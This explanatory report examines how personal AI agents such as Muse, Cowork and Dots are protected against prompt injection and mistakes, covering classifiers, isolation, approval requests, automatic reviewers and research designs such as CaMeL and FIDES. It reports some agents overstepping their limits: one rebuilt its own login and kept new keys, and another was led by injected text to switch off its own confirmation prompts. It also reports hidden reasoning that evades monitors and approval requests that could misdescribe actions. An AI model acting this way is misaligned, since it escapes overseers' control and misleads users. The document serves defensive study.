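The figure of 0.01% sounds like one task in 10,000, but Anthropic counts completions. A completion is normally a single output of the model, and a long task can require hundreds. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and each completion carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one attempt in a task with 200 completions would be:

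1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

That would be one long task in 50. The true share is probably much lower, because Anthropic gives 0.01% as an upper limit and a model that meets an obstacle may try several ways around it in the same task. Still, the 0.01% isn't a rate per task. It also covers only attempts to get around restrictions, so it wouldn't include an agent that misreads a request and deletes the wrong folder when it has permission to delete.

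Any such count also depends on what the monitor can detect. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. Part of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehavior that is harder to detect. However, OpenAI bases this concern mostly on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and its other evaluations also found better behavior. For instance, GPT-6 Astra was much less likely than Sol to make unauthorized transactions or lose data in realistic browsing and office settings. So behavior probably did improve, but it is uncertain by how much.

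### Do mistakes cost users more than attacks?

The public cases suggest that mistakes have so far harmed users more than attacks have. Lemkin, Yue and Robb were real users whose agents did damage, whereas none of the nine security findings described earlier involved a confirmed theft from a real user. Mistakes can also happen during any task, because they don't require an attacker. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta's agent "can and will still make mistakes", and that the company's own early use of it didn't always go as planned.

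But these cases are a poor sample, because a deleted mailbox is obvious to its owner and all three users had an audience for their complaints. Someone whose agent leaked a contract may never find out. The known accidents also did limited damage. Lemkin got his data back, and Usman lost an evening. An attacker, by contrast, would choose to take valuable data, such as bank details.

Whether mistakes or attacks cost users more depends on how often each happens and on the average loss. Suppose that one task in 10,000 ends in a mistake that costs the user $50, an average of half a cent per task, and that one task in 270,000 ends in a successful attack, as in the earlier illustration. With these invented figures, mistakes would be 27 times as common as attacks, but total losses would be equal if the average attack cost $1,350. A stolen payroll file or an emptied account could easily cost more than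 that, which would make attacks the larger problem.

No published figure can replace the invented ones. The makers' rates describe how agents behave in tests and internal use, attack success rates are measured only when an attack is present, and neither measures financial cost. To settle the question, makers would have to report how many tasks their customers' agents carry out, how many end in a deletion, message or payment that the user didn't want, what each one cost, and how many involved planted instructions. The last number would be the hardest to obtain, because an agent that sends the wrong file to a stranger leaves much the same record in the mail service whether it misread the request or followed a hostile email. Someone would have to examine what the agent had read before it acted.

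## How do makers design agents to limit the damage?

Makers expect some attacks and mistakes to get past the model, so they add layers of protection around it. Classifiers inspect what the model reads and writes, isolation limits what its programs can reach, a separate service holds the passwords, and other software checks each action before it takes effect. Each of these layers has gaps. Researchers have also designed agents whose security doesn't depend on the model's judgment. These agents offer firmer security guarantees, but they can't do every task an ordinary agent can, and most are still experimental.

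### Training the model

The first layer of defense is the model, which Anthropic and OpenAI both train to resist planted instructions. OpenAI built an AI attacker to help with this training. The attacker drafts an instruction and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would respond, including reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. The attacker can revise its draft several times before finalizing it. OpenAI says the attacker found kinds of attack that human testers had missed, and could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps.

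Training probably stops more attacks than any other layer. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that most of the attacks on ChatGPT it knew of had failed because the model refused to cooperate, though this leaves out any attacks OpenAI didn't notice. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that an earlier version of the model behind Muse was susceptible to attackers who adapt their methods.

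Makers have to continue this work with every new model and every new kind of attack, but they can't take it so far that the agent ignores legitimate instructions such as the company's expense guidelines.

### Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers scan all untrusted content that enters the model's context and look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. When they detect an attack, they adjust the model's behavior. According to Sheasha, Muse uses a separate service to check both what goes to the model and what comes back.

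How much protection classifiers give depends on their quality. In Anthropic's November 2025 browser test, the original safeguards reduced the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to only 7.6%, while the improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

Classifiers can miss attacks that still work on the model. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which disguised instructions got past commercial filters, including Microsoft's and Meta's, up to 100% of the time. The target model still interpreted the instructions correctly and followed them. Classifiers also tend to miss the scam-like messages described earlier.

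The main drawback of classifiers that look for planted instructions is false alarms. One survey of 1.2 billion web addresses found about 15,300 planted instructions, or one per 78,000 addresses. If a classifier caught all of them but also flagged 1% of harmless pages, it would raise about 780 false alarms for every real attack. An agent that stopped at each alarm would be very annoying to use, so makers have a reason to set their classifiers to flag fewer pages or to have the agent respond mildly to alarms.

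Some monitors check what the agent does instead of what it reads. *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Microsoft's Guardian Agents, which monitor other agents and restrict their access when they detect risky behavior. Such a monitor could also catch an agent that goes beyond its task without being attacked. But it can react only to behavior it can detect, and by then the agent may already have sent an email it shouldn't have.

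### Isolation

Isolation limits the damage after the model makes a mistake. Muse gives each user a virtual machine in Meta's cloud and divides it into two parts. One part, which Meta calls the runtime cell, contains the harness, the user's working files and the agent's tools, and has its own file system and network connection. A program with full administrator rights inside the cell has only limited rights on the machine around it. More sensitive data and the security services are kept outside the cell, because the agent handles text from strangers inside it.

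Makers also isolate agents by limiting their network access. *The frontier labs just made agent egress control official* (Daljeet, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex blocks internet access by default while the agent works, and that a user who turns it on chooses which sites to allow. Anthropic's Claude Code sends its traffic through a checkpoint outside the sandbox.

These limits protect the rest of the computer and block most routes to an attacker's server. They don't help when the attacker uses a permitted route, as in the January attack on Cowork, where the stolen file went to Anthropic's own service. Isolation also depends on the software that enforces it. The researchers who took over a Muse user's machine escaped the isolated environment through a flaw in Linux.

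Restricting an agent's internet access makes it less useful. An agent without access can't download a hotel bill, for example, but each site the user allows is another route through which private data could leak.

### Hidden credentials

Muse never sees the credentials it uses, and Meta says in its release that this applies even to passwords the user types into the agent's browser. An attacker who hijacks the model therefore can't keep using a password after the user stops the agent.

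Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describes what Microsoft learned from Azure SRE Agent, which helps engineers keep cloud services running. During an early test, the agent's short-lived key for GitHub expired. The agent studied its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure and prompted a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new keys in its own files for reuse. Microsoft counts this among several failures caused by normal agent behavior rather than a clever attack. The harness, which is the software around the model, was supposed to determine the agent's authority, but the agent had access to everything it needed to replace that part of the harness. Microsoft responded by moving control out of the model and into the harness.

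Hiding a credential doesn't limit what the agent can do with the account, and there may be other keys to protect. The Mac flaw that Wardle found let malware take the token that controls Muse itself and use the agent without any of the hidden passwords. The store that holds all the credentials is also a valuable target, so the maker has to defend it especially well.

### Checks on outgoing actions

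OpenAI analyzes attacks in terms of sources and sinks. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as an email. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending data to another party. An attack needs both, so makers can still guard the sinks even if they can't make every source safe.

ChatGPT's link check, described earlier, is one such guard, and it can show the user exactly what information would leave the conversation. OpenAI uses the same mechanism for pages the agent opens in Atlas and for searches in Deep Research.

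An agent must not be able to turn off its own safeguards. Kashyap and colleagues describe a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, in which hostile text led the agent to change a settings file so that it no longer asked for confirmation. It then ran the attacker's command.

Sentinel, a separate program, runs on the same virtual machine as Muse but outside the cell. According to Meta, nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it.

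### One email through Muse

Suppose the employee from the earlier example has connected a mailbox to Muse, allowed it to read and send messages, and asked it to send the finished expense report to the accounts department. The email goes through these steps:

1. The employee's request travels over a secure connection from the phone app to the employee's virtual machine.
2. The harness, inside the cell, assembles the context and sends it to the model, which runs elsewhere. The separate safety service inspects the request and the model's response.
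3. The model outputs a request to send an email with the report attached. The harness doesn't have the real credentials for the mailbox, so it can't send the email by itself.
4. Sentinel looks for an existing permission that covers the action. If there isn't one, it shows the employee an approval request, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). David Singleton of Meta has said that these requests go directly to the user without passing through the model, so a hijacked model can't reword them.
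5. After approval, the message goes to the mail service with the real credentials, which the model never sees. Muse adds the action to a record that the employee can inspect.

Suppose a hostile message in the mailbox causes the model to try to send the report to a stranger. The classifiers might detect the attack in step 2. If they don't, Sentinel should stop the email in step 4, because the employee hasn't approved it. But if a standing permission covered all outgoing mail, Sentinel would match the email to that permission and let it through.

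An ordinary mistake could pass every check. If the model misreads €88 as €38, the report still goes to the right department with the employee's approval, and only someone who compares it with the receipt will notice.

Sentinel and the stored credentials are on the same machine as the cell, so NebuSec's attack exposed them all by gaining full control of that machine. Meta could move Sentinel and the credentials to a separate machine, but more of the user's private data might then have to leave the machine that Meta presents as the user's own.

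Users also have to trust Meta. Its policies forbid it to look inside a user's virtual machine, but Singleton told Wired that it would be technically possible. Meta has announced a version called Muse Confidential VM, in which only the user holds the encryption key. This would prevent Meta from looking inside, but a hostile email could still arrive through a mailbox the user has connected.

### How Cowork and Dots compare

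Anthropic's cloud version of Cowork isolates its components more than Muse does, because connector tokens never enter its sandbox. An attacker who fully controlled the sandbox might still be able to make the agent request connector calls until the session ended.

The local version is less isolated because its harness runs outside the virtual machine. Isolation is weakest when Cowork operates the screen, because the virtual machine no longer separates the agent from the user's real programs and signed-in accounts. This is a good reason to follow Anthropic's order of preference and use the screen last.

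Checks on outgoing actions also work less well when an agent operates the screen. When an agent sends an email through a connector, software can check the recipient and the attachment in the request. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) explains that a click looks harmless in itself and that its effect depends on what is under the cursor. The same click could open a menu or submit a payment.

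Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, so a malicious page it opens there is separate from the files on its owner's laptop. That separation weakens if the owner also lets the Dot work on the laptop. When a Dot does unprompted research, it has read-only access, so a hostile email it finds can't make it act through the owner's connected apps.

### Paying outsiders to find the gaps

All three makers test their own protections and pay outsiders to look for flaws. Meta's program for Muse has a top reward of $300,000 and offers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that succeeds against one user.

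OpenAI (2026) started a separate bounty for safety problems in March. It covers attacks that hijack an agent and make it leak private information or take a harmful action, if they work at least 50% of the time. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a top reward of $7,500. Microsoft's bounty for Copilot typically doesn't pay for prompt injections that affect only the attacker.

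The 50% rule makes reports easier to verify, but it excludes attacks that could do a lot of harm. If a criminal sent a hostile email to 10,000 users of an agent, an attack that worked 10% of the time would hijack up to 1,000 agents.

A report of a prompt injection may also be less useful to the maker than a report of an ordinary bug. It may add only one more training example, unless it reveals a missing check outside the model.

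### Fixing the plan before reading

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives designers the rule of thumb that a model's mistake or an attacker's planted instruction can make an agent do anything it can do at its user's request. Some researchers therefore design agents so that other software prevents certain kinds of harm even when a model is fooled.

One approach, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans the task and calls the tools, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. This keeps instructions in a hostile email from reaching the model that can act, but the email can still influence the data that the quarantined model extracts, such as an amount or an address.

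CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, addresses this second problem too. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads anything untrusted. For the expense report, the program might find the hotel's email, extract the total, add it to the spreadsheet, and send the spreadsheet to accounts. A special interpreter runs the program. It records where each value came from and checks that record against a set of rules before every tool call.

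A hostile instruction in the hotel's email can't add a step, because the plan already exists. It could still make the quarantined model return a false total, or a false address if the program took the recipient from the email. But the interpreter would have a record of where the address came from and could block its use.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the paper that introduced the system, reports CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% that an undefended agent solved. The guarantees cover only what the rules forbid and don't ensure that the extracted figures are correct.

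CaMeL is also hard to add to an existing product. Most agents choose each tool call after seeing the previous result, while CaMeL needs a program written in advance and an interpreter to run it. Kashyap and colleagues point out that a maker would have to rebuild the software that coordinates its agent's tools.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control lets the agent keep choosing its steps as it goes. Microsoft's system for this, FIDES, gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data.

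When the agent combines several pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label in each case. It is trusted only if every source was trusted, and the people who may read it are those who could read all of the sources. For sources with reader lists *R*₁ to *R*ₙ, the list for the result is:

*R* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ

Before each tool call, a program outside the model checks the labels against a rule. Microsoft's sample rule for chat messages lets the agent send a message if everything in its context is trusted, or if every recipient is on the list *R*. Otherwise the user has to decide.

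The expense report could have the following labels, if the employer has specified that the accounts department may read receipts:

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Trusted | Employee, accounts |
| The company's expense guidelines | Trusted | All staff |
| The hotel's email and bill | Untrusted | Employee, hotel, accounts |
| A salary letter | Trusted | Employee, human resources |
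| The report, made from the first three | Untrusted | Employee, accounts |
| The report with the salary letter attached | Untrusted | Employee |

The agent can send the plain report to accounts without asking the user, because accounts is on the report's list of allowed recipients. If a planted instruction leads the agent to attach the salary letter, the list shrinks to the employee alone, and the program stops the email and asks the user. It would do the same if the agent tried to send the plain report to a stranger. The program never reads the planted instruction, so persuasive wording makes no difference.

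The labels also prevent some honest mistakes. Microsoft gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also emailed him. Once the agent has read both emails, Alex is the only person on the list of those allowed to see what it writes, so it can't reply to Marco without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could have replied without asking.

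The drawback of these labels is that the program would have stopped even a harmless reply to Marco about lunch, because they record what the agent has read, not what it used in the reply.

Someone also has to assign the labels correctly. GitHub's connector now labels files from private code collections as trusted and files from public ones as untrusted. This default is sensible, but a private collection may contain a document that an outsider wrote. Under the sample rule, an agent that has read only trusted data may send it to anyone, so a simple mistake could still expose a salary letter.

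Microsoft says its earlier research showed that information-flow control can reduce how often an agent has to ask a person. The system is available as an experimental option in GitHub's command-line agent, where it doesn't yet cover all tools, and in Microsoft's software kit for building agents.

### Extending the idea to screens and operating systems

Labels are hard to apply to a screenshot, which may show a website's own buttons next to a stranger's comment. Seip and colleagues built a system, SA-CUA, that first hides the whole screen from the privileged model. It then uncovers only the regions that fixed rules identify as trusted, such as toolbars and menus. The agent can't click or type anywhere else.

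SA-CUA starts with everything hidden, which makes errors less dangerous. If the rules overlook a trusted button, the agent may fail at its task, but no hostile text gets through. An earlier system tried to hide only what was untrusted. When the same mid-sized model, Qwen3.8-27B, did the labeling in both systems, the earlier one left 44.1% of the untrusted free text visible and SA-CUA left none.

SA-CUA requires the user to list trusted websites and email contacts in advance, and its guarantee doesn't hold if someone hacks one of those sites.

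Kashyap and colleagues put the checks in the operating system instead. An agent has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or contact a server from a computer, whatever tool it uses. Their system, Argus, records what the user asked for and compares it with what the agent's programs try to do through the kernel. If an operation doesn't fit the task, Argus stops that program and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can find another way to finish.

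Argus's main advantage over CaMeL is that it can protect an existing agent without changes to it. In tests with four commercial and open models, it stopped 74.1% of attacks on average, with results ranging from 61.1% to 100% depending on the model. The agents kept 96.8–98.4% of their usefulness on ordinary tasks.

About a quarter of attacks still succeeded on average, so Argus falls well short of guaranteeing protection. Fixed checks handle the common cases, but Argus must also judge whether an unusual operation fits the user's request, and that judgment can be wrong. It also protects only the computer it runs on. An email sent through a connector may look much like the agent's normal traffic to the same service, so Argus would suit a programming agent better than one that works mainly in a mailbox.

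### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Critics of strict separation object that it rules out much of the work people want agents to do. An agent can't always plan before it reads. If a user writes "deal with the requests in this morning's email", the plan depends on the email. Even for the expense report, the agent may have to read before it can finish planning, if the hotel's message says the bill is on a website.

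Designers can let the quarantined model return only a small piece of information, such as a date, a number, or "yes" or "no". This blocks long hostile instructions, but Seip and colleagues argue that even a single yes or no can be enough to send the agent down the path an attacker wants. A restricted answer can also fit the required format and still be wrong, for example if the model returns a stranger's bank account number instead of the hotel's.

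Asking the user to confirm each value would solve this in principle, but people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading them.

SA-CUA checks values against independent sources. Suppose the user wants a software package that prints colored text, and the agent finds a name in a forum post. The name is untrusted because whoever wrote the post could be promoting malware. A component that hasn't seen the name uses trusted sources to work out which answers would be acceptable. Ordinary software then checks whether the name matches one of them. The post's text can't influence the decision, because no component that reads it takes part. An attacker can still make the check fail, but can't get a name of their choice accepted.

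This recovers a large part of the lost work. On tasks adapted from a benchmark for attacks on computer use, SA-CUA completed 86.2% with Qwen3.8-27B, while a version of CaMeL for computer use completed 18.5%. No attack on SA-CUA succeeded. The objection therefore holds for the strictest designs, but not for separation in general.

An agent cannot verify information when no independent source has it. It can recognize a well-known software package, and it can compare a hotel's web address with a list of trusted sites. But if a new supplier's invoice contains a bank account number that appears nowhere else, the agent has nothing to compare it with, and someone at the company will have to call the supplier to confirm it.

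## How much protection do approval requests and user settings give?

Approval requests protect users less than they seem to, because people who see many requests approve almost all of them. In an experiment by Anthropic, paid professional testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Limits on what an agent can access protect users more, since they work even when the user isn't paying attention.

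### When the agents ask

In Cowork, the user chooses a mode for the whole task and a permission for each connector tool. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains how the two combine:

| Permission for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without an automatic check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks | Runs, unless an automatic check flags the action as risky | Runs |
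| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Blocked | Never runs | Never runs | Never runs |

The label "Needs approval" is easy to misunderstand. Even if an employee has chosen it for sending email, Cowork in Auto mode sends each message without showing it to them first, unless the check flags it. "Always allow" usually removes the check too, so someone who chose it to avoid approval prompts in Manual mode has less protection after switching to Auto than someone who never changed the setting.

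Setting a tool to "Always ask" restores the approval request in every mode, but only for that tool. The agent may be able to get the same information through a different tool without asking.

In late October 2026, Anthropic began making Auto the default mode on individual and Team plans for people who hadn't already chosen one. Enterprise plans still start in Manual. Cowork asks before permanent deletions, but Anthropic warns that this protection doesn't cover computer use, so an agent working through the screen could delete a file without asking.

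Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that need the user's explicit permission in every mode, such as entering potentially sensitive information. In Manual mode, the user can allow one action, allow all actions on the current website, or refuse. Allowing all actions on a site saves clicks, but it also permits ones that the current task doesn't need.

Muse asks for approval before sensitive actions such as sending mail or buying something, according to Gear Live (2026). Keverenge reports that Dots also ask before sensitive actions. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users choose what a Dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time.

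### Who writes the request

An agent can write an approval request as an ordinary chat message, or separate software can generate one from the action the agent is about to take. The two may look alike on a phone, but a chat message doesn't stop the agent from acting before the user answers.

Summer Yue told OpenClaw to wait for her approval, but the instruction existed only in the conversation, so nothing enforced it. According to Sheasha, approval requests in Muse come instead from Sentinel, which the agent can't override.

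An approval request written by the agent can also misdescribe what the agent is about to do. If a hostile email has led the agent to attach a salary letter, the agent might still ask, "Shall I send the expense report to accounts?" A request that software builds from the outgoing email can show the actual recipient and the name of the attached file.

Anthropic took a similar precaution with the automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checker sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. Otherwise, the agent could persuade the checker that the user had already agreed to something. The agent's explanations could mislead a human reviewer in the same way.

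Even an accurate approval request helps only if the user understands it. Most office workers can judge whether an email is going to the right person, but few can judge a request to run forty lines of code.

### Do people read the requests?

Browser makers faced this problem before agents existed. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt of 25.4 million browser warnings, in which people clicked through 70.2% of those that Chrome showed when it couldn't confirm that a connection was secure. Digital Applied also cites a 2020 review that found that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it two or three times.

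The best data for agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's product for programmers, whose users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure was 93%. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands that a careful user would also approve, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

Anthropic tested whether people pay attention to permission requests by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

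The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and this should have made them more careful. On the other hand, they weren't working on their own projects, and people whose own files are at risk might look more closely. The experiment also used programming commands, so the 13.6% isn't an estimate of how often an office worker would notice an email going to the wrong address.

Other evidence suggests that many users don't review requests closely. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Even these users, who have technical training and a habit of checking work, check the result more than the steps that produced it.

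Many users also stop the requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior among OpenAI's own staff, where a sizable minority let the company's Codex agent run any command beginning with "python". Such a rule allows almost anything, because the agent can put any code in the program it runs. Asking too often can therefore lead users to turn off the requests altogether.

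### Why frequent requests fail, and what automatic review changes

An example from Trębacz and colleagues shows how rarely a user who reads approval requests would find one to reject. Of 10,000 actions by Codex, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. A separate AI reviewer approved 713 of them and rejected 7. A person who spent 15 seconds on each request would need three hours to read all 720 and find those seven. After a few hundred harmless requests, most people will expect the next one to be harmless too.

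With the reviewer on, the agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven rejections and stopped to ask the user about the other three. The user would get three requests instead of 720, and each would be about something the reviewer had found suspicious.

OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which can lead it to treat an approval rule as an obstacle. The reviewer decides only whether a proposed action should run.

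In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, so having them review everything it allowed would have caught only about 5% of its misses.

Anthropic has reasons to welcome this result, since fewer interruptions make its agent more attractive and it published the study to explain a change of default that it was already making. In its earlier, less favorable test, the check missed 17% of 52 risky actions that Anthropic's agents had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" something might not have agreed to its permanent deletion. Anthropic wrote that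 for someone who carefully reviews every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

Few people fit that description for long. Automatic review is probably an improvement for a user who would otherwise approve everything, but not for someone who gets two requests a day and reads both. Testers found ways to mislead OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system ever to guarantee security.

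Automatic review can also reduce privacy. When Cowork uses a browser or the user's screen, the check can access the latest screenshot, and Anthropic may keep a copy.

### Which settings limit a loss most

The table ranks the user's choices by how much each one limits the loss if the agent has already made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions.

| Choice | Why it limits a loss | What can still go wrong |
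|---|---|---|
| 1. A separate folder or account | The agent can't leak or damage what it can't reach | It can lose or leak whatever is there; computer use can reach outside the folder |
| 2. Read-only access | The agent can't delete files or send messages through that connection | It may leak what it reads by another route, such as a website |
| 3. Fewer connectors | Each one removed takes away private data, a source of hostile text or a way to send data out | The remaining connectors work as before |
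| 4. No stored payment method | The agent has no card or wallet to spend from | A shop where the agent is signed in may have its own record of the card |
| 5. Backups that the agent can't reach | The user can restore deleted or overwritten files | Backups don't undo a leak, and recent ones may contain the agent's errors |
| 6. Only trusted plug-ins | The user is less likely to install malicious code | A trustworthy plug-in can still pass on a stranger's instructions |
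| 7. Removing old access | A forgotten connection can't cause a loss months later | This gives no protection while the connection is in use |

The first four choices limit the damage from a failure, whatever its cause. Backups come next because they help only after a loss, and only with damaged or missing files. Choosing plug-ins carefully makes an attack less likely, but it depends on the user's judgment and does little once a bad plug-in is running. Plug-ins can include programs that run on the user's computer with the same permissions as any other program, so one bad choice could also bypass the protection of the separate folder. For someone who installs many plug-ins, choosing them carefully should rank much higher.

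The order also depends on what the user has to lose. A photographer with the only copies of a client's pictures should start with backups, while a lawyer with confidential files should start with a separate folder.

Removing old access takes only a few minutes. Claude's browser extension has a page that lists every site where the user has chosen "always allow" and lets the user withdraw that permission. The user has to disconnect linked accounts separately.

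### One employee's setup, before and after

Suppose the employee with the expense report set up Cowork quickly. Cowork can reach the whole Documents folder and the work mailbox, and the employee chose "Always allow" for reading and sending. The employee also connected a cloud-storage account in January for another project and installed a currency plug-in from an unknown developer.

| | Before | After |
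|---|---|---|
| Files | The whole Documents folder | A new folder with copies of the 14 receipts |
| Mailbox | Reads and sends without asking | Not connected |
| Cloud storage | Still connected from January | Disconnected |
| Plug-ins | A currency converter from an unknown developer | None |
| Originals | In the folder that the agent can edit | In the old folder and in a backup |
| Who sends the report | The agent | The employee |

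In the first setup, a hostile email could lead the agent to send a salary letter to a stranger. The employee would see no approval request, and the automatic check would skip the sending tool because it is set to "Always allow". The only remaining protections would be the model's resistance to the email's instructions and the classifiers that scan what it reads.

To switch to the second setup, the employee copies eleven photographs and saves three receipts from the mailbox, which might take five minutes. The agent still does the slow part, reading the receipts and building the spreadsheet. If the agent follows an instruction planted in the hotel bill, it can leak at most the details of one work trip from this folder.

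The employee still has to check the figures against the receipts before sending the file, and loses the convenience of having the agent collect the receipts and send the report by itself on the last Friday of each month.

Someone who files many reports could use a separate mailbox that receives only receipts, set sending to "Always ask" and block deletion. They would then get one approval request per report, with one recipient to check. They should read each request carefully, because in Auto mode their answer replaces the automatic check for that tool. A scheduled report may wait for the answer or finish without sending the email.

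### Can users be expected to watch for trouble?

Anthropic doesn't expect Cowork users to check every command, but asks them to watch for unexpected patterns, such as the agent opening files they didn't mention or a task that keeps growing. Dartmouth gives its staff much the same advice.

In *Is Claude Cowork safe?*, wonderingaboutai and ToxSec share PromptArmor's objection that Anthropic markets Cowork to people without technical training. ToxSec, a security specialist, suggests checking a connector's source, permissions and code before installing it, but predicts that most people won't do any of this and so wants someone to vet connectors before they reach users. Techlicious similarly says of Muse that people will naturally click through an agent's requests without reading them closely, because they use it to avoid busywork.

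The makers are right that some decisions require the user's input. No outside check could determine whether Matt Robb wanted a particular buyer to have his address that evening. Users who watch their agents can also limit a loss, as Yue did when she stopped hers.

But a user can't notice an attack that shows nothing on the screen, such as EchoLeak or NebuSec's attack on Muse. Users also can't watch an agent that works while they sleep. Anthropic acknowledges this for scheduled tasks and advises users not to schedule any that read sensitive files, send messages or make purchases. Following that advice would rule out much of what people want from an always-on agent.

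The experiment with the paid testers supports the critics on this point. If professionals miss most clearly dangerous commands, an office worker is unlikely to spot a subtle attack. But users do exercise judgment when asked about what they want. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Makers can reasonably ask users to decide what an agent should do and what it may access, but they need other ways to detect attacks.

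Users can make those decisions only if the product explains them clearly. In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, Privacy International questioned OpenAI's promise to users of its 2025 agent that "you're always in control". Privacy International asked which permissions the agent needed, how it managed them, and what other data it was processing when a user told it to look at their calendar and email.

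Some experts would rather not connect their accounts at all. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity specialist, told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he doesn't trust Muse, Dots or any other agent on the market with access to his email and bills, although he would love to have one handle them. He worries that an attacker could exploit the agent or that the agent could go beyond its instructions.

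## What changes when millions use agents, and who answers for the harm?

When millions of people use the same agent, a failure rate that one user could reasonably ignore can harm many people every month, including some who never chose to use an agent. The person harmed usually bears the loss at first, and needs a contract, a payment rule or a law to make someone else pay for it.

### Ten million users: a hypothetical calculation

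Suppose ten million people use the same agent. Nobody has published how many users meet a hostile page or email in a month, or how often attacks work outside tests, so all the rates below are assumptions. If each affected user meets one attack a month, the expected number of victims is:

users × share who meet an attack × share of attacks that succeed

| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
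| Share of users who meet an attack each month | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Users who meet an attack | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Victims each month | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

The high case has 10,000 times as many victims as the low case, although each assumption differs by a factor of only 100. The high case is probably too pessimistic for today's products, because some of those 10,000 people would have noticed a theft and reported it.

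The web survey mentioned earlier gives a rough check on the first row. If one address in 78,000 contains a planted instruction, an agent that opens 300 random pages a month has about a 0.4% chance of encountering one. Among ten million users, that would affect about 38,000 a month, between the middle and high cases. But agents don't open pages at random, not every planted instruction is an attempt at theft, and the survey didn't cover email.

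The 1% success rate cited in *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* (Borah, 2026) is a share of test attacks, not of sessions, so a thousand sessions with nothing hostile in them would produce no victims. The rate therefore doesn't support the article's claim that thousands of sessions a day make a successful attack a statistical certainty.

Mistakes add up in the same way. If each user gives the agent 20 tasks a month, and one task in 10,000 ends in a mistake that costs $50, the ten million users together lose $1 million a month. The average loss is ten cents per user, but all of it falls on the 20,000 people who lose $50 each.

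### One attack can reach many users

Users of the same product mostly share the same models and safeguards, so an attack that works on one user will often work on others. This correlation doesn't change the average number of victims, but it makes months with very many victims more likely.

In the middle case, 10,000 users encounter an attack each month, and an average of 100 of them (1%) become victims. If each user's outcome were independent, almost every month would have between 70 and 130 victims. At the other extreme, each month's attack would work on either everyone or nobody, so 99 months in 100 would have no victims and the remaining month would have 10,000.

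For *n* users who meet an attack, a success rate *p*, and a correlation *ρ* between any two users' outcomes, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is:

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

This is about 10 victims with no correlation, 315 with a correlation of 0.1, and 995 with perfect correlation.

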